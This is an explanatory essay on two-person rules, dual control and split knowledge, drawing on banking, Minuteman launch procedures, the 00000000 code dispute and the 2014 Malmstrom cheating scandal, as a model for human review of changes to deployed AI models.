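# Two-person rules from nuclear weapons and banking, applied to changes in AI models

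## What a two-person rule is and what it can stop

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part before an action can happen. *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text on communications security, describes such a rule for a safe that holds secret cryptographic keys. The safe has two combination locks, and no one person may know both combinations. The two people who open it must both stay for as long as anyone is handling the keys.

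American nuclear forces use two-person rules to prevent anyone from having access to weapons alone, and banks use them for vaults and large payments. Companies that run AI models could also use them, since a single employee with the right access could change what a chatbot tells millions of people. The Secure Controls Framework's *Two-Person Rule* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of security measures for organisations, already calls for two people whenever someone changes any sensitive technology system. How much this would protect an AI model depends on what the second person can notice, which varies considerably between forms of the rule.

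### The forms of the rule

The strictest form of a two-person rule requires two people to be in the same place at the same time. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the American government's most sensitive computer systems, published official definitions in its 2015 glossary. Two-person integrity, which applies to cryptographic keying material, requires at least two authorised people to be present, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task. Two-person control is a separate term for continuous surveillance by two such people, and a note in the glossary links it to the cryptographic material of nuclear command and control.

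The wording about detection is an important part of the Committee's definition. A guard who stands beside a technician without understanding the work can confirm that nobody took anything, but he cannot tell a correct procedure from a subtly wrong one, so he does not count as a second person under the definition.

Several related terms describe similar controls. A no-lone zone is an area where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. The *no-lone zone (NLZ)* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds that they must stay within sight of each other. The US Air Force calls its formal rule the Two-Person Concept, which requires that no lone person be able to tamper with a nuclear weapon or a critical component. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* similarly prohibits unrestricted lone access to a nuclear explosive.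 In banking and payments the usual term is dual control, which means that two people must act together to open, release or approve something. The *dual control* entry from the payment-card industry's PCI Security Standards Council makes both people equally responsible for protecting the material and allows neither to use it alone. NIST's *dual authorization* entry requires "the presence and actions" of two people, so it would not be enough for the second person only to watch.

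Two people can also satisfy a two-person rule without meeting. For example, one employee, the maker, enters a payment that takes effect only after another, the checker, approves it, perhaps an hour later from a different office. NIST's *SoD* (separation of duty) entry includes a statement of this form that R. S. Sandhu and P. Samarati published in 1994. It lets any authorised user go first and any other authorised user go second, so it doesn't prevent the maker from choosing the checker.

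Approval in sequence gives the checker more time to review a request than joint presence does, because nobody is waiting. However, the checker sees only a record of the action, so even a careful checker can approve the wrong thing if the record is wrong or incomplete.

Split knowledge applies to a secret rather than a procedure. It divides the secret so that each holder knows only one part and neither part works alone. NIST's *split knowledge* entry gives definitions of different strength. The weakest requires only that separate people control separate parts and nobody knows the whole. An eight-digit combination split in half would qualify, but each holder would have only 10,000 possibilities left to try, compared with 100 million for a stranger. The stronger definition, which NIST wrote for cryptographic keys, requires that a share give its holder no knowledge of the key.

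For example, the secret digit 7 can be split between two holders. One gets a digit drawn at random, say 4. The other gets the digit that brings the sum to 7, ignoring any tens, which here is 3. The holder of the 4 cannot rule out any of the ten possible secrets, because the other share could be any digit from 0 to 9. Repeating the procedure for each digit, with a new random draw each time, protects a secret of any length.

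NIST's definition also covers schemes with *n* shares in which any *k* can be combined to rebuild the key, while *k* − 1 shares reveal nothing except possibly the key's length. With five holders and a threshold of two, the key can still be rebuilt if one holder falls ill, but there are ten pairs who could conspire.

Split knowledge and dual control are often used together. The PCI Security Standards Council requires people who manually handle a cryptographic key to divide knowledge of it between them. If two people each knew the whole key, either could bypass dual control by using it alone.

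Segregation of duties is the loosest form. It gives the successive steps of a process to different people, who need not act at the same time. The Virginia IT Agency's *Separation of Duties* entry describes the aim as assigning responsibilities so that no one "has control of an entire process". In NIST's example, one person prepares a paycheck and another authorises it. An organisation can enforce the separation statically, by barring anyone from holding both roles, or dynamically, by checking at the time of access that the same person is not filling both. NIST classes the two-person rule as an example of dynamic separation.

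Segregation of duties overlaps with maker and checker but covers more. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), from the US credit union regulator NCUA, gives the example of a wire transfer divided among an initiator, an approver and a reconciler. The approver can block a bad transfer, but the reconciler compares the records afterwards and so can only expose it. That may be enough when a mistake is easy to reverse, but not when the money is gone before the records are compared.

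### Three threats

*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice for Sandia National Laboratories, quotes a US government definition of the two-person rule that gives the example of two bank officials both signing a large cashier's cheque. Pedersen finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't say what the second signature protects against. It could protect against three things, and a design that works well against one can be useless against another.

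The threat most people have in mind is a malicious insider. Such a person can still do harm under a two-person rule, but he must first find a partner, and anyone he approaches may report him to the security office. According to the NIST requirement reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.04*, separating duties lowers the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", which leaves out the case of two people who agree to act together.

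The rule also does little against someone who can threaten both people at once. Pedersen opens with two such robberies. In November 1983, six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards each held keys and knew part of the vault combination. An employee working with the robbers had told them which two. They poured a flammable liquid over both guards, who gave in, and the gang left with three tons of gold. In December 2004, another gang seized relatives of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast who both had vault keys, made the officials let them in after closing, and stole £26.5 million. Both vaults had some form of split access, and its main effect was to show the criminals whom to coerce.

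Honest mistakes are a different problem, because the person who makes one is not hiding anything and would welcome the correction. The second person helps by looking at the work afresh. *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), from the FDIC, the American agency that insures bank deposits, describes how one person's work proves the accuracy of another's. That holds only if the second person does some work. Split knowledge does not improve accuracy, because two key holders can combine their shares correctly and still decrypt the wrong file.

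The remaining threat is an outsider who has obtained one employee's access, for instance by stealing a password. If a payment or software change needs approval from another account, the thief can file a request but cannot approve it. The rule works here even if the checker is not especially skilled, as long as the checker asks the employee whose account filed the request about anything unexpected.

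A two-person rule stops working when one person can supply both halves. Pedersen's earliest detailed case, the Great Gold Robbery of 1855, is an example. A British railway company carried gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris in safes that each had two locks with different keys, and it kept the keys off the train. A career criminal named Edward Ager got a wax impression of one key from a railway employee. He took an impression of the other himself, from a key in an unlocked cupboard in Folkestone. With a copy of each, he could open the safes on the journey, which the railway had assumed would take two people.

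In 1904, a committee of American bankers complained that safe-deposit attendants often handled both of the keys needed to open a box. The customer was supposed to use one key and the company the other, but attendants used both as a courtesy, sometimes with the customer out of sight. An employee today gets around a two-person rule in a similar way when he borrows a colleague's login to approve his own request.

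### The arithmetic of a second person

The rule is appealing because multiplying small probabilities gives an even smaller one. All the numbers that follow are invented to show how the multiplication works and where it fails.

Suppose 1 employee in 1,000 is malicious. If an organisation forms pairs at random, the chance that both members of a pair are malicious is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

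If 1 in 1,000 employees is malicious, the chance that both members of a pair are malicious is 1 in a million. This thousandfold improvement is well worth one extra salary, but it assumes independence, meaning that the malice of one member gives no information about the other. Random pairing makes this assumption plausible. If malicious employees recruit friends or ask for the same shifts, so that a malicious employee has a 10% chance of a malicious partner, the rate rises to 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. The same applies to stolen access. An attacker with a 2% chance of controlling any given account has a 0.04% chance of controlling both, unless a single attack can compromise them together, such as an infected email sent to the whole office.

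For mistakes, suppose the maker errs in 1% of cases and the checker misses 10% of the errors. Then

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001,

and 0.1% of cases go through with an error in them. Now replace the checker with a deferential one, who trusts the maker and misses 80%. The result is 0.8%, hardly better than having no checker.

The calculation also depends, less obviously, on the checker's independence, because the miss rate has to be the rate for the errors this maker makes. A checker may catch nine out of ten typical slips and still miss most of the maker's if both learned the job from the same faulty manual or are reading the same misleading screen. The calculation also assumes that the maker's error rate stays fixed, but someone who knows that a colleague will check everything may take less care. If the maker's error rate rises from 1% to more than 1.25%, the maker and the deferential checker together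 let through more errors than the maker alone did before.

The least intuitive figure concerns choice. Suppose that an organisation has 50 people who can approve a request, and that each would wave a bad one through with probability 5%. If the system assigns an approver at random, a bad request succeeds 5% of the time. If the maker may choose, what counts is whether at least one of the fifty would say yes:

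1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

So even if a rule looks 95% effective for any single approver, there is about a 92% chance that at least one approver would let the change through. The maker still has to find that person, but he can go by colleagues' reputations, and if a refusal leaves no record, he can ask someone else. Asking fourteen people gives him a slightly better than even chance of finding one who will approve.

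This figure also assumes that one approver's lapse is unrelated to another's. Here, that independence helps the attacker, because a dishonest maker can exploit differences among approvers. If all fifty applied exactly the same standard, they would accept or refuse together, and asking more of them would not raise the maker's chance of approval above the original 5%. Being able to choose a partner also makes the one-in-a-million figure too low. If 1 in 1,000 employees is malicious, the chance of at least one accomplice among 50 possible partners is nearly 5%, so the chance that a given employee is malicious and has an accomplice available is about 1 in 20,000.

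### What can change in a deployed AI model

The AI models at issue are mostly language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which take in text and produce more text. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to users. Users see a single product, but it has several parts that staff can change separately. A model change is any change to what users receive.

The system prompt is the developer's standing written instructions to the model, placed before the user's message. It is ordinary prose, from a few lines to many pages long, and might include instructions to answer politely or decline certain requests. An employee with access can rewrite it in a text editor, and the new wording can reach every new conversation within minutes.

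A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has billions of them, and a training process adjusts them gradually until the model's output fits the examples or scores that the developers supply. A checkpoint is a file of the weights saved at some moment. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and users get the one that developers load onto their servers. Replacing that file with another is a checkpoint swap.

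Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data than the original training, to make it better at some task or to change its manner. It produces either a complete new set of weights or a small add-on set that adjusts the old ones. In a fine-tune merge, the company adopts the result into the version that serves users.

The software around the model may include filters that screen what users send and what the model returns. Other code controls which checkpoint answers which user, how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and whether the model can search the web or run programs. Changing this software can alter a user's experience as much as new weights would, even if the checkpoint and system prompt stay the same.

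Employees make all of these changes through computers, often from different places, so the rule naturally takes the form of a maker who makes the change and a checker who then reviews it. The checker sees only what the review tool shows. That can be the full text of a system prompt with the altered sentence marked, but for a fine-tune merge it might be a file name, the maker's description and a table of test scores.

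## American nuclear weapons: from early custody to the missile launch crew

During the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons around the world, and at some bases one person could reach them alone. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, quotes a report by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, about airfields in Germany and Turkey. A foreign pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with operational American weapons, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When visitors asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

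Nobody was watching the sentry either. A second sentry would have helped if the first turned dishonest or lost his nerve, but a hostile garrison could have overpowered two sentries almost as easily as one. American officials eventually adopted a two-person rule to guard against a lone insider, and coded locks to prevent the unauthorized use of weapons that might fall into the wrong hands.

### Who proposed the rule and the locks

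Fred Iklé was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that then worked for the Air Force. His memorandum on accidental and unauthorised nuclear detonations appeared on 15 October 1958. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, describe it as a key document in a wider discussion already under way. They mention two proposals: locks on the weapons themselves and more use of environmental sensors. These sensors keep a warhead from arming until it has been through conditions that only real use would produce. In Anderson's examples, a missile warhead must undergo zero gravity, and an artillery shell must undergo an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity.

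In a later account, reproduced in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé recalled that before 1957 the weapons had no safety locks and one man alone could have set one off. He wrote that his study recommended coded locks and having two people always in charge of critical controls, and that RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon. Wellerstein and Kelly do not mention the two-person recommendation. Their summary is only a few lines long, so the omission may mean little, but Iklé's memory is still the main evidence that he proposed the rule.

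It is also unclear whether Iklé originated the rule or recommended that the services extend something some units already did. *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, an encyclopedia entry, dates the "two-man rule" to the late 1950s, which could be before or after October 1958. The rule it describes required two people to act simultaneously to use any nuclear weapon. The Air Force's later rule also covers maintenance, storage and transport, where a lone person could do harm long before anyone tried to fire the weapon.

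The origin of the coded locks is clearer, although accounts disagree about dates. These locks, called permissive action links, are built into a warhead and block arming until someone enters the right code. In National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 American weapons then dispersed to NATO commands. The memorandum is dated 6 June 1962, so it cannot have been a response to the Cuban missile crisis that October, although Anderson presents it as one. According to the encyclopedia entry, most American nuclear weapons received the locks in 1962. That seems early, since Kennedy issued the order in the middle of that year and it applied only to the NATO weapons.

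### Splitting the code

A coded lock protects against two custodians who agree to misuse a weapon, which the two-person rule cannot do. If the code is kept elsewhere, they can steal the bomb but cannot arm it.

Anderson explains that a technician who exposed a weapon's lock during maintenance, for example to replace its power supply, might learn the code. If every weapon had the same code, that technician could then unlock all of them. One option was to give each small batch of weapons its own code.

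Another precaution is to split a code between two custodians. Early warhead locks took a four-digit code, so a custodian who held half of it would have only two digits left to guess. Anderson notes that the code would have to be eight digits long to make up for this, unless the custodians hold numbers that they must add together to get the code.

It is not clear when American forces first split lock codes between custodians, but they split launch codes now. The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) forbid any individual to have a combination of codes and coding devices that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. The same rule applies to teams that carry codes and teams that install them. This is stricter than an ordinary two-person rule because even if a whole courier team conspired, its members would still lack part of the information.

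### Who counts as a second person

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), also known as Air Force Instruction 91-104, sets out the Two-Person Concept in detail. "Surety" is the military's word for the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced the instruction in March 2020, and an amendment followed in April 2022. Most of the rules carried over, including the five requirements for members of a two-person team. Each member must:

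1. hold certification under the Personnel Reliability Program
2. know the nuclear surety requirements of the task
3. be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure
4. have completed nuclear surety training
5. have a designation to perform the task.

The third requirement matters most. Like the official definition of two-person integrity, it rules out anyone who does not understand the work, even someone who has passed every background check. The requirements apply to a particular task, so that person might still qualify for a different one.

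The word "promptly" matters too, because a colleague who realizes the next morning that something was wrong is too late to stop it. The Air Force also requires team members to take immediate steps to stop an incorrect procedure and to report it to a supervisor, so someone who notices a mistake but defers to a senior colleague has not met this requirement.

Establishing that a particular person has this ability is harder. Under the 2020 rules, a commander authorises each team member and a supervisor verifies that the person meets the requirements. Team members train with an instructor and repeat the training every 15 months. The training includes a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, with a pass mark of 80%, on topics such as security, mishap reporting and the Two-Person Concept. Someone could do well on that test and still be slow to spot a wrong move during a specific repair, so much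 depends on the supervisor's judgement.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies the rule about detection to all the armed services, not just the Air Force. At least two authorised people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule permits otherwise. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures.

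### Screening people and restricting pairs

The Personnel Reliability Program, since renamed the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, covers people who handle nuclear weapons or control access to them. It is concerned more with trustworthiness and fitness than with technical skill. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about the missile force, Wiese reports that the program's monitors check whether people are mentally, physically and personally capable of the work. The program is meant to remove people who might try to launch without an order or refuse to turn a key when they receive one.

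Screening and pairing reinforce each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 candidates is malicious and screening removes nine out of ten of the malicious ones. About 1 in 10,000 of the remaining candidates is then malicious, and the chance that both members of a random pair are malicious falls from 1 in a million to about 1 in 100 million. A tenfold reduction in the risk from individuals thus becomes a hundredfold reduction for pairs. As before, this holds only if malicious people end up together by chance.

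At least one member of a two-person team must have full, rather than interim, certification under the reliability programme. A pilot with only interim certification may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, because there is no second person in the cockpit to compensate.

Entry controllers, who decide who may enter a protected area, may not form a team with anyone inside it. The Air Force gives no reason, but a controller at the door has a poor view of what a technician is doing and has a separate job to do. If the controller counted as a partner, one technician could work alone inside while the paperwork listed two people. Entry controllers must also follow the Two-Person Concept at their own post.

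The 2020 rules also bar anyone with access to a category of secrets called Sigma 14 from joining a two-person team that could reach a weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines Sigma 14 as sensitive information about how vulnerable nuclear weapons are to a deliberate unauthorised detonation, including ways to bypass their protections. A team member has to know enough to recognise a wrong act, but the people who know most about defeating a weapon's safeguards cannot serve. The Air Force evidently considers the danger of giving them physical access greater than the benefit of their expertise.

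### No-lone zones and the opportunity to tamper

Each unit must identify its no-lone zones. Since 2020, the Air Force has required clear markings at the internal entry points but prohibited external signs, which would show an intruder where to look. Someone who does not qualify for a two-person team, such as an outside repairman, may enter to do a specific job if a full team escorts him. One qualified escort is not enough, because the repairman cannot act as a check on the escort.

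A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon or critical component. Anyone who detects a violation must report it, even if the person touched nothing and meant no harm.

This may seem harsh, but the alternative is to wait for evidence of tampering, and skilled tampering may leave none. The Air Force treats critical components similarly. If staff store a certified component improperly, it loses its certification unless an investigation positively rules out tampering. A rule about opportunity is also easier to enforce than one about intent, because a colleague can see that someone was alone with a weapon but not what that person meant to do.

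The same definition makes the rule more flexible than a simple headcount. If three people are working in a zone, one may go into a lavatory, out of the others' sight, if nothing in it gives access to the weapon and the others know where he is. A momentary breach is not a violation if nobody had a chance to do anything wrong. Team members may also lose sight of each other briefly when a task makes constant observation unsafe or physically impossible. NIST's definition of a no-lone zone is stricter and requires the two people to stay within sight of each other.

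The 2013 instruction allowed deviations from the Two-Person Concept only when a weapon system's own safety rules specifically authorised them, or when an emergency immediately threatened the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon or critical component. War exercises did not count as emergencies.

Under the current missile safety rules, a commander may deviate from a specific rule in an emergency and must report the deviation as soon as practical. But even in an emergency, no one may fire a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

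The 2020 edition added a narrow third deviation for maintenance at missile launch centres. After all critical components have left the launch centre, one qualified person may monitor a particular door, as long as two combination locks secure the entrance. In one version of the procedure, the person at the door knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also puts a numbered seal on the door and confirms the number with an office elsewhere when it applies the seal and again when it breaks it. In the other version, the person at the door knows neither combination and the maintenance team divides them among its members. In both versions, split knowledge of the combinations partly replaces a second observer.

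### Seals for when nobody is watching

Two people can't practically watch every switch and cover all the time, so the Air Force also uses seals. One kind is made of a soft material that the installer crimps with a die, leaving a distinctive mark. Another kind locks permanently and has a unique serial number. The installer wires the seal to a switch, cover, handle or lever, so that anyone who operates or opens it has to break the seal or the wire.

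A seal cannot stop a determined person, but it lets the next inspector see that someone has been there. An intruder could try to hide this by breaking the seal, doing the damage and fitting a new one that looks the same. The Air Force guards against this by combining a two-person rule with segregation of duties, each of which covers a weakness in the other. Only a two-person team may install seals and verify that they are intact, and different people must store and account for the seals and dies. If both installers were dishonest, they would still need a spare seal, and the storekeeper could discover during a count that one was missing.

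In a missile launch centre, a two-person team inspects the seals on the launch control panel and other sensitive equipment whenever the crew changes, and at least every 24 hours. Someone who broke a seal just after an inspection could go undetected for up to a day. If all the seals on a piece of equipment are broken or doubtful, two people must keep it under continuous control until they have restored or replaced the seals.

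The Air Force does not allow seals to replace two-person control of a device if an operational code that nobody can overwrite has passed through it. A broken seal would show that someone might have read the code, but too late to keep it secret, and nobody could change it. Seals work better for components that technicians can retest or take out of service.

### Launching a Minuteman missile

The United States has kept Minuteman nuclear missiles in underground silos since the early 1960s. Two officers in a launch control centre are responsible for a group of missiles. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the officers at Delta One, a former centre in South Dakota, would have launched their ten missiles. Wiese and the Air Force's safety rules add details of the current system. Some of the steps depend on equipment that physically requires two people, while others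 depend on the officers following instructions.

**Authenticating the order.** Only the president could authorise a launch. An alarm would sound in the centre, and the officers would verify a coded message heard over a speaker. Under the current rules, both officers must authenticate an order before they start to enable or launch a missile. This step relies on discipline, because the launch switches cannot detect whether the second officer compared the codes himself or took his colleague's word.

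The officers would then unlock a small red safe above the deputy commander's control panel and take one launch key each. The lock is a physical barrier, but once the safe is open, only the officers' discipline keeps one of them from taking both keys.

**Reading back the codes.** Each officer would insert a key and strap into a chair. The commander would call out letters and numbers, and the deputy would verify and repeat each one. This also depends on discipline, because a deputy who repeated the code without checking it would sound the same as one who checked.

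Wiese's article compares enabling a missile to cocking a pistol before pulling the trigger. Enabling is a hardware control because the missile cannot launch until it receives the correct code. Even two officers who agreed to act without orders would need that code.

Both officers at Delta One had to turn their keys in unison, and the switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, cites a similar arrangement for the Titan II, another American missile. Wiese describes a newer version in which the two-person crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, one control for each hand. The hardware thoroughly enforces the requirement for enough hands on the controls, but it would work just as well if one officer had deceived or threatened the other.

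A successful key turn sends one launch vote to the missile. A second vote must come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post. If it comes from another centre, four officers in two places have taken part, which makes it harder for one officer to intimidate the others. However, both crews act on the same order. If a false order somehow had valid authentication codes, the second crew would probably accept it for the same reason as the first.

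The safety rules require a "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes, so that other launch centres have time to recognise and inhibit a launch command from a single centre. This delay would hardly be needed if a single vote could never launch a missile, so a lone vote could apparently take effect when the timer runs out, unless another centre cancels it. An Air Force code controller told Wiese that one crew can't launch by itself, but this seems slightly too simple.

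An immediate launch would require another crew to send its own vote, whereas a lone vote may launch the missile after a delay unless another crew cancels it. The hardware provides the delay and the means to cancel, but people have to notice the unauthorised command and respond. Crews are instructed to begin inhibiting the launch immediately.

The Air Force therefore normally requires at least two launch centres in each squadron to monitor every operational missile and be able to inhibit it. If a missile would accept a launch command from one centre and no other centre could monitor and inhibit that missile, personnel must manually lock its safety switch in the safe position. The rules allow one crew member to sleep on duty in normal conditions, but not when authentication materials are out of their locked container or when the centre is operating without another centre to check it.

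The Air Force also has to make sure an authorised launch can go ahead if someone refuses to take part. An officer who will not turn his key prevents his own crew from voting, but two other crews can still supply the votes. Wiese reports that several launch centres can together override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. If every crew on the ground were compromised, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio.

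## Where the nuclear rule gave way: sleeping crews, shared test answers and presidential orders

The two officers in a Minuteman launch centre had to watch each other whenever they were near the launch controls. According to Blair (2015), a former launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton University, crews slept on duty anyway and the Air Force knowingly ignored it. While one officer slept, the other was effectively alone with the controls, although the duty roster listed two people.

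### Naps and the change of 1977

Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. With fewer crews, each crew would have to return to duty sooner, so the command decided to let officers nap during a shift. It then needed something to replace the sleeping officer's oversight.

The remedy was a programme called Rivet Save, which changed the equipment in 1977. The command took the missiles' enabling code out of the launch centres and installed a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew dialled in a code sent with the launch order. Blair quotes the command's own history for that year, which gives the purpose as preventing an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept".

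The code requirement was a stronger barrier to launching than the rule it relaxed. Two officers who agreed to act without orders could previously have enabled their missiles, but afterwards they could not because they lacked the code. Some danger remained because someone at a higher headquarters had to hold the code, but far fewer places needed guarding against unauthorized launches.

However, a code cannot do the second person's other jobs. An officer whose partner is asleep could still tamper with equipment or copy secret material. The current ban on sleeping while authentication materials are unlocked and the seals on the launch panel partly address this risk.

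Blair's statement that crews slept before the rules allowed it rests mainly on his own experience. The official history supports him on the reason for the new equipment, but it doesn't establish how common sleeping was before the rules changed.

### The dispute over 00000000

Blair also claims that before 1977 the code for enabling Minuteman missiles was 00000000, and that the crews all knew it. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the Pentagon replied that the Air Force had never used that code to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

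Blair answered with the Air Force's technical manuals. A manual with revisions from June 1973 shows a panel with eight wheels for entering a code, all set to zero, and gives this as their setting "under normal conditions". A launch was not a normal condition, so this alone doesn't prove that the wheels stayed at zero during one, but the launch checklist had a step for turning the enabling switch and none for entering a different code. Blair adds that he and thousands of other crew members could attest that the zeros stayed in place.

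The manual of March 1978 no longer gives a row of zeros as the normal setting, and its checklist adds a step in which a crew member enters an unlock code before turning the switch. According to Blair, this was the first mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962. He accuses the Air Force of showing Congress the new panel without explaining that it had replaced an older one.

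Other people offer some support. In an article republished by Common Dreams (2014), the journalist Eric Schlosser wrote that more than one source had told him about the eight zeros. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had made sure the missiles had working locks. When Blair told him years later that everyone had known the combination, McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged", according to Blair in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*.

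Both sides could be technically truthful if the Air Force regards eight zeros as the panel's resting position rather than a code. Blair would still be right about what matters for security. The official history describes removing the enabling code from the launch centres in 1977, so the code, whatever its digits, must have been there before then. The dates are less certain. Blair's claim goes back to 1962, but Schlosser writes that American missiles got coded switches only in the early 1970s, and the manual pages Blair reproduces are from 1973.

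Because everyone inside the launch centre knew the combination to the lock, security there depended mostly on the two-person rule, even if a diagram would have shown the lock as a second safeguard. If Blair is right, one of the two people was often asleep during this period.

### Blast doors left open

Officers could nap only under certain conditions. One was that both had to be awake whenever the launch centre's blast door was open, because otherwise an intruder could enter while only one officer was awake to defend it.

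Crews broke this condition at least twice in 2013, at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in April and at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in May. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing the Associated Press, reported that the officers had deliberately left the doors open while one of them slept. The Air Force gave both members of each crew administrative punishments. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who commanded the nuclear missile and bomber forces, said the problem was discipline, not training. The magazine also reported that neither incident compromised the missiles' security.

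The second officer didn't prevent the violation in these cases, because he or she was either asleep or taking part in it. Two incidents are too few to show how often crews committed such violations. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, but it mixes mechanical faults with security lapses and some deliberate violations, so we can't calculate a rate from it either.

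### Cheating at Malmstrom

The Air Force discovered a much larger failure at Malmstrom in January 2014. Investigators looking into illegal drug use searched missile officers' phones and found answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Burns (2014) reported in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* that the tests covered emergency war orders, the messages for targeting and launching missiles. Four junior officers, whom investigators called "the librarians", were at the centre of the exchange. One text message included a photograph of a classified answer.

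The number of suspects grew quickly, from 34 in the first official count, reported in Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*, to 92 by late January. The final figure, given on 27 March at the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), was 100 officers under investigation, nine of whom investigators had cleared. Officers had begun sharing answers by November 2011 and continued for two years.

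The 91 officers still implicated were nearly half of the launch officers at Malmstrom. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* puts the total at roughly 190. The main investigation had substantiated 79 cases by the time it reported. Five of these were officers who knew about the cheating but did not report it, according to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, and the rest had sent, received or asked for answers. Five is probably too low for the number who knew, because investigators searching phones can find a message more easily than they can find out what an officer overheard.

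The pass mark was 90%, but commanders sometimes used scores to decide promotions, so crew members felt they needed 100%. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who had succeeded Kowalski, said at the briefing that none of these officers had needed the answers to pass. That is hard to verify because the cheating had made their test scores unreliable.

The Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership* described an official finding that leaders demanded perfect scores but tacitly condoned ways of helping people who might fall short. Of the missile officers whom investigators surveyed, 60.2% agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour. The investigators still concluded that no commander had known about the specific methods of cheating.

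The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the commander of the whole wing resigned. A year later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reported that 16 officers had received punishments that included a reprimand and loss of pay. Most of the others received milder administrative penalties.

### What the cheating shows about collusion

The officers at Malmstrom had the certification required for a two-person team, and the Air Force had screened them for reliability. Yet for two years, none of them stopped the cheating by reporting it. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said things could have been very different if one person had spoken up.

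This is a problem for any calculation that treats two colleagues as independent. Suppose that the Air Force had paired Malmstrom's 190 officers at random. With 91 of them implicated, the chance that both members of a crew were implicated would be

91/190 × 90/189 ≈ 0.23.

So nearly a quarter of crews would have had two officers who had taken part in the cheating or kept quiet about it, and half would have had one. The proportion with two could have been higher if friends served together, or lower if the schedule separated them.

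The case shows how readily certified colleagues will cover for a breach they consider minor. It gives little information about grave breaches, so the 23% should not be used to estimate how many crews might collude to misuse a weapon. Sending a colleague a test answer can feel like a favour, especially if instructors and superiors seem to expect it. An officer who did so might well report a colleague who asked for help launching a missile without orders.

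There is also no evidence that the cheating brought anyone closer to an unauthorised launch. Wilson said that it never put the safety or security of the nuclear force at risk. That is plausible for deliberate misuse, because test answers don't give an officer the unlock codes, and other launch centres could try to inhibit an unauthorised command. But the tests covered how to handle real launch orders, so an officer who had relied on shared answers might be less likely to catch a partner's mistakes.

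Wilson also said that investigators had found no cheating at the other missile bases. They had questioned crews there but had not searched phones as they had at Malmstrom, where questions alone had exposed nothing for two years. Their failure to find cheating at the other bases is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

### When more guards mean less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding security forces at nuclear facilities may reduce security in three ways. A single cause can defeat several protections at once (common-mode error). Each guard may rely on the others to do the work (social shirking). People may also take greater risks because the extra protection makes them seem acceptable (overcompensation).

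To illustrate the effect of shirking with invented numbers, suppose a lone guard misses 10% of intruders. Two equally attentive guards, working independently, would both miss only 1%. If each relaxes because the other is there, the pair does worse than the lone guard once each misses more than about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is slightly more than 0.10. The guards would have to become much less attentive before adding the second one did net harm, but they could lose most of the benefit well before that.

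Extra guards cannot prevent failures that affect every guard at once. If there is a 5% chance that the same false message deceives everyone on duty, the chance of failure is at least 5% whether there are two guards or ten. This alone reduces the benefit of extra guards but does not make them dangerous.

Extra guards become dangerous when each one is also a potential traitor. If 1 guard in 1,000 is malicious and any guard can open the gate alone, a force of 20 has about a 2% chance of including someone who will. Under a two-person rule, the force would need to include two malicious guards, and the chance of that is about 0.02%, as long as malicious guards don't recruit each other. Sagan's argument is therefore more worrying when each guard has full access than when two must act together.

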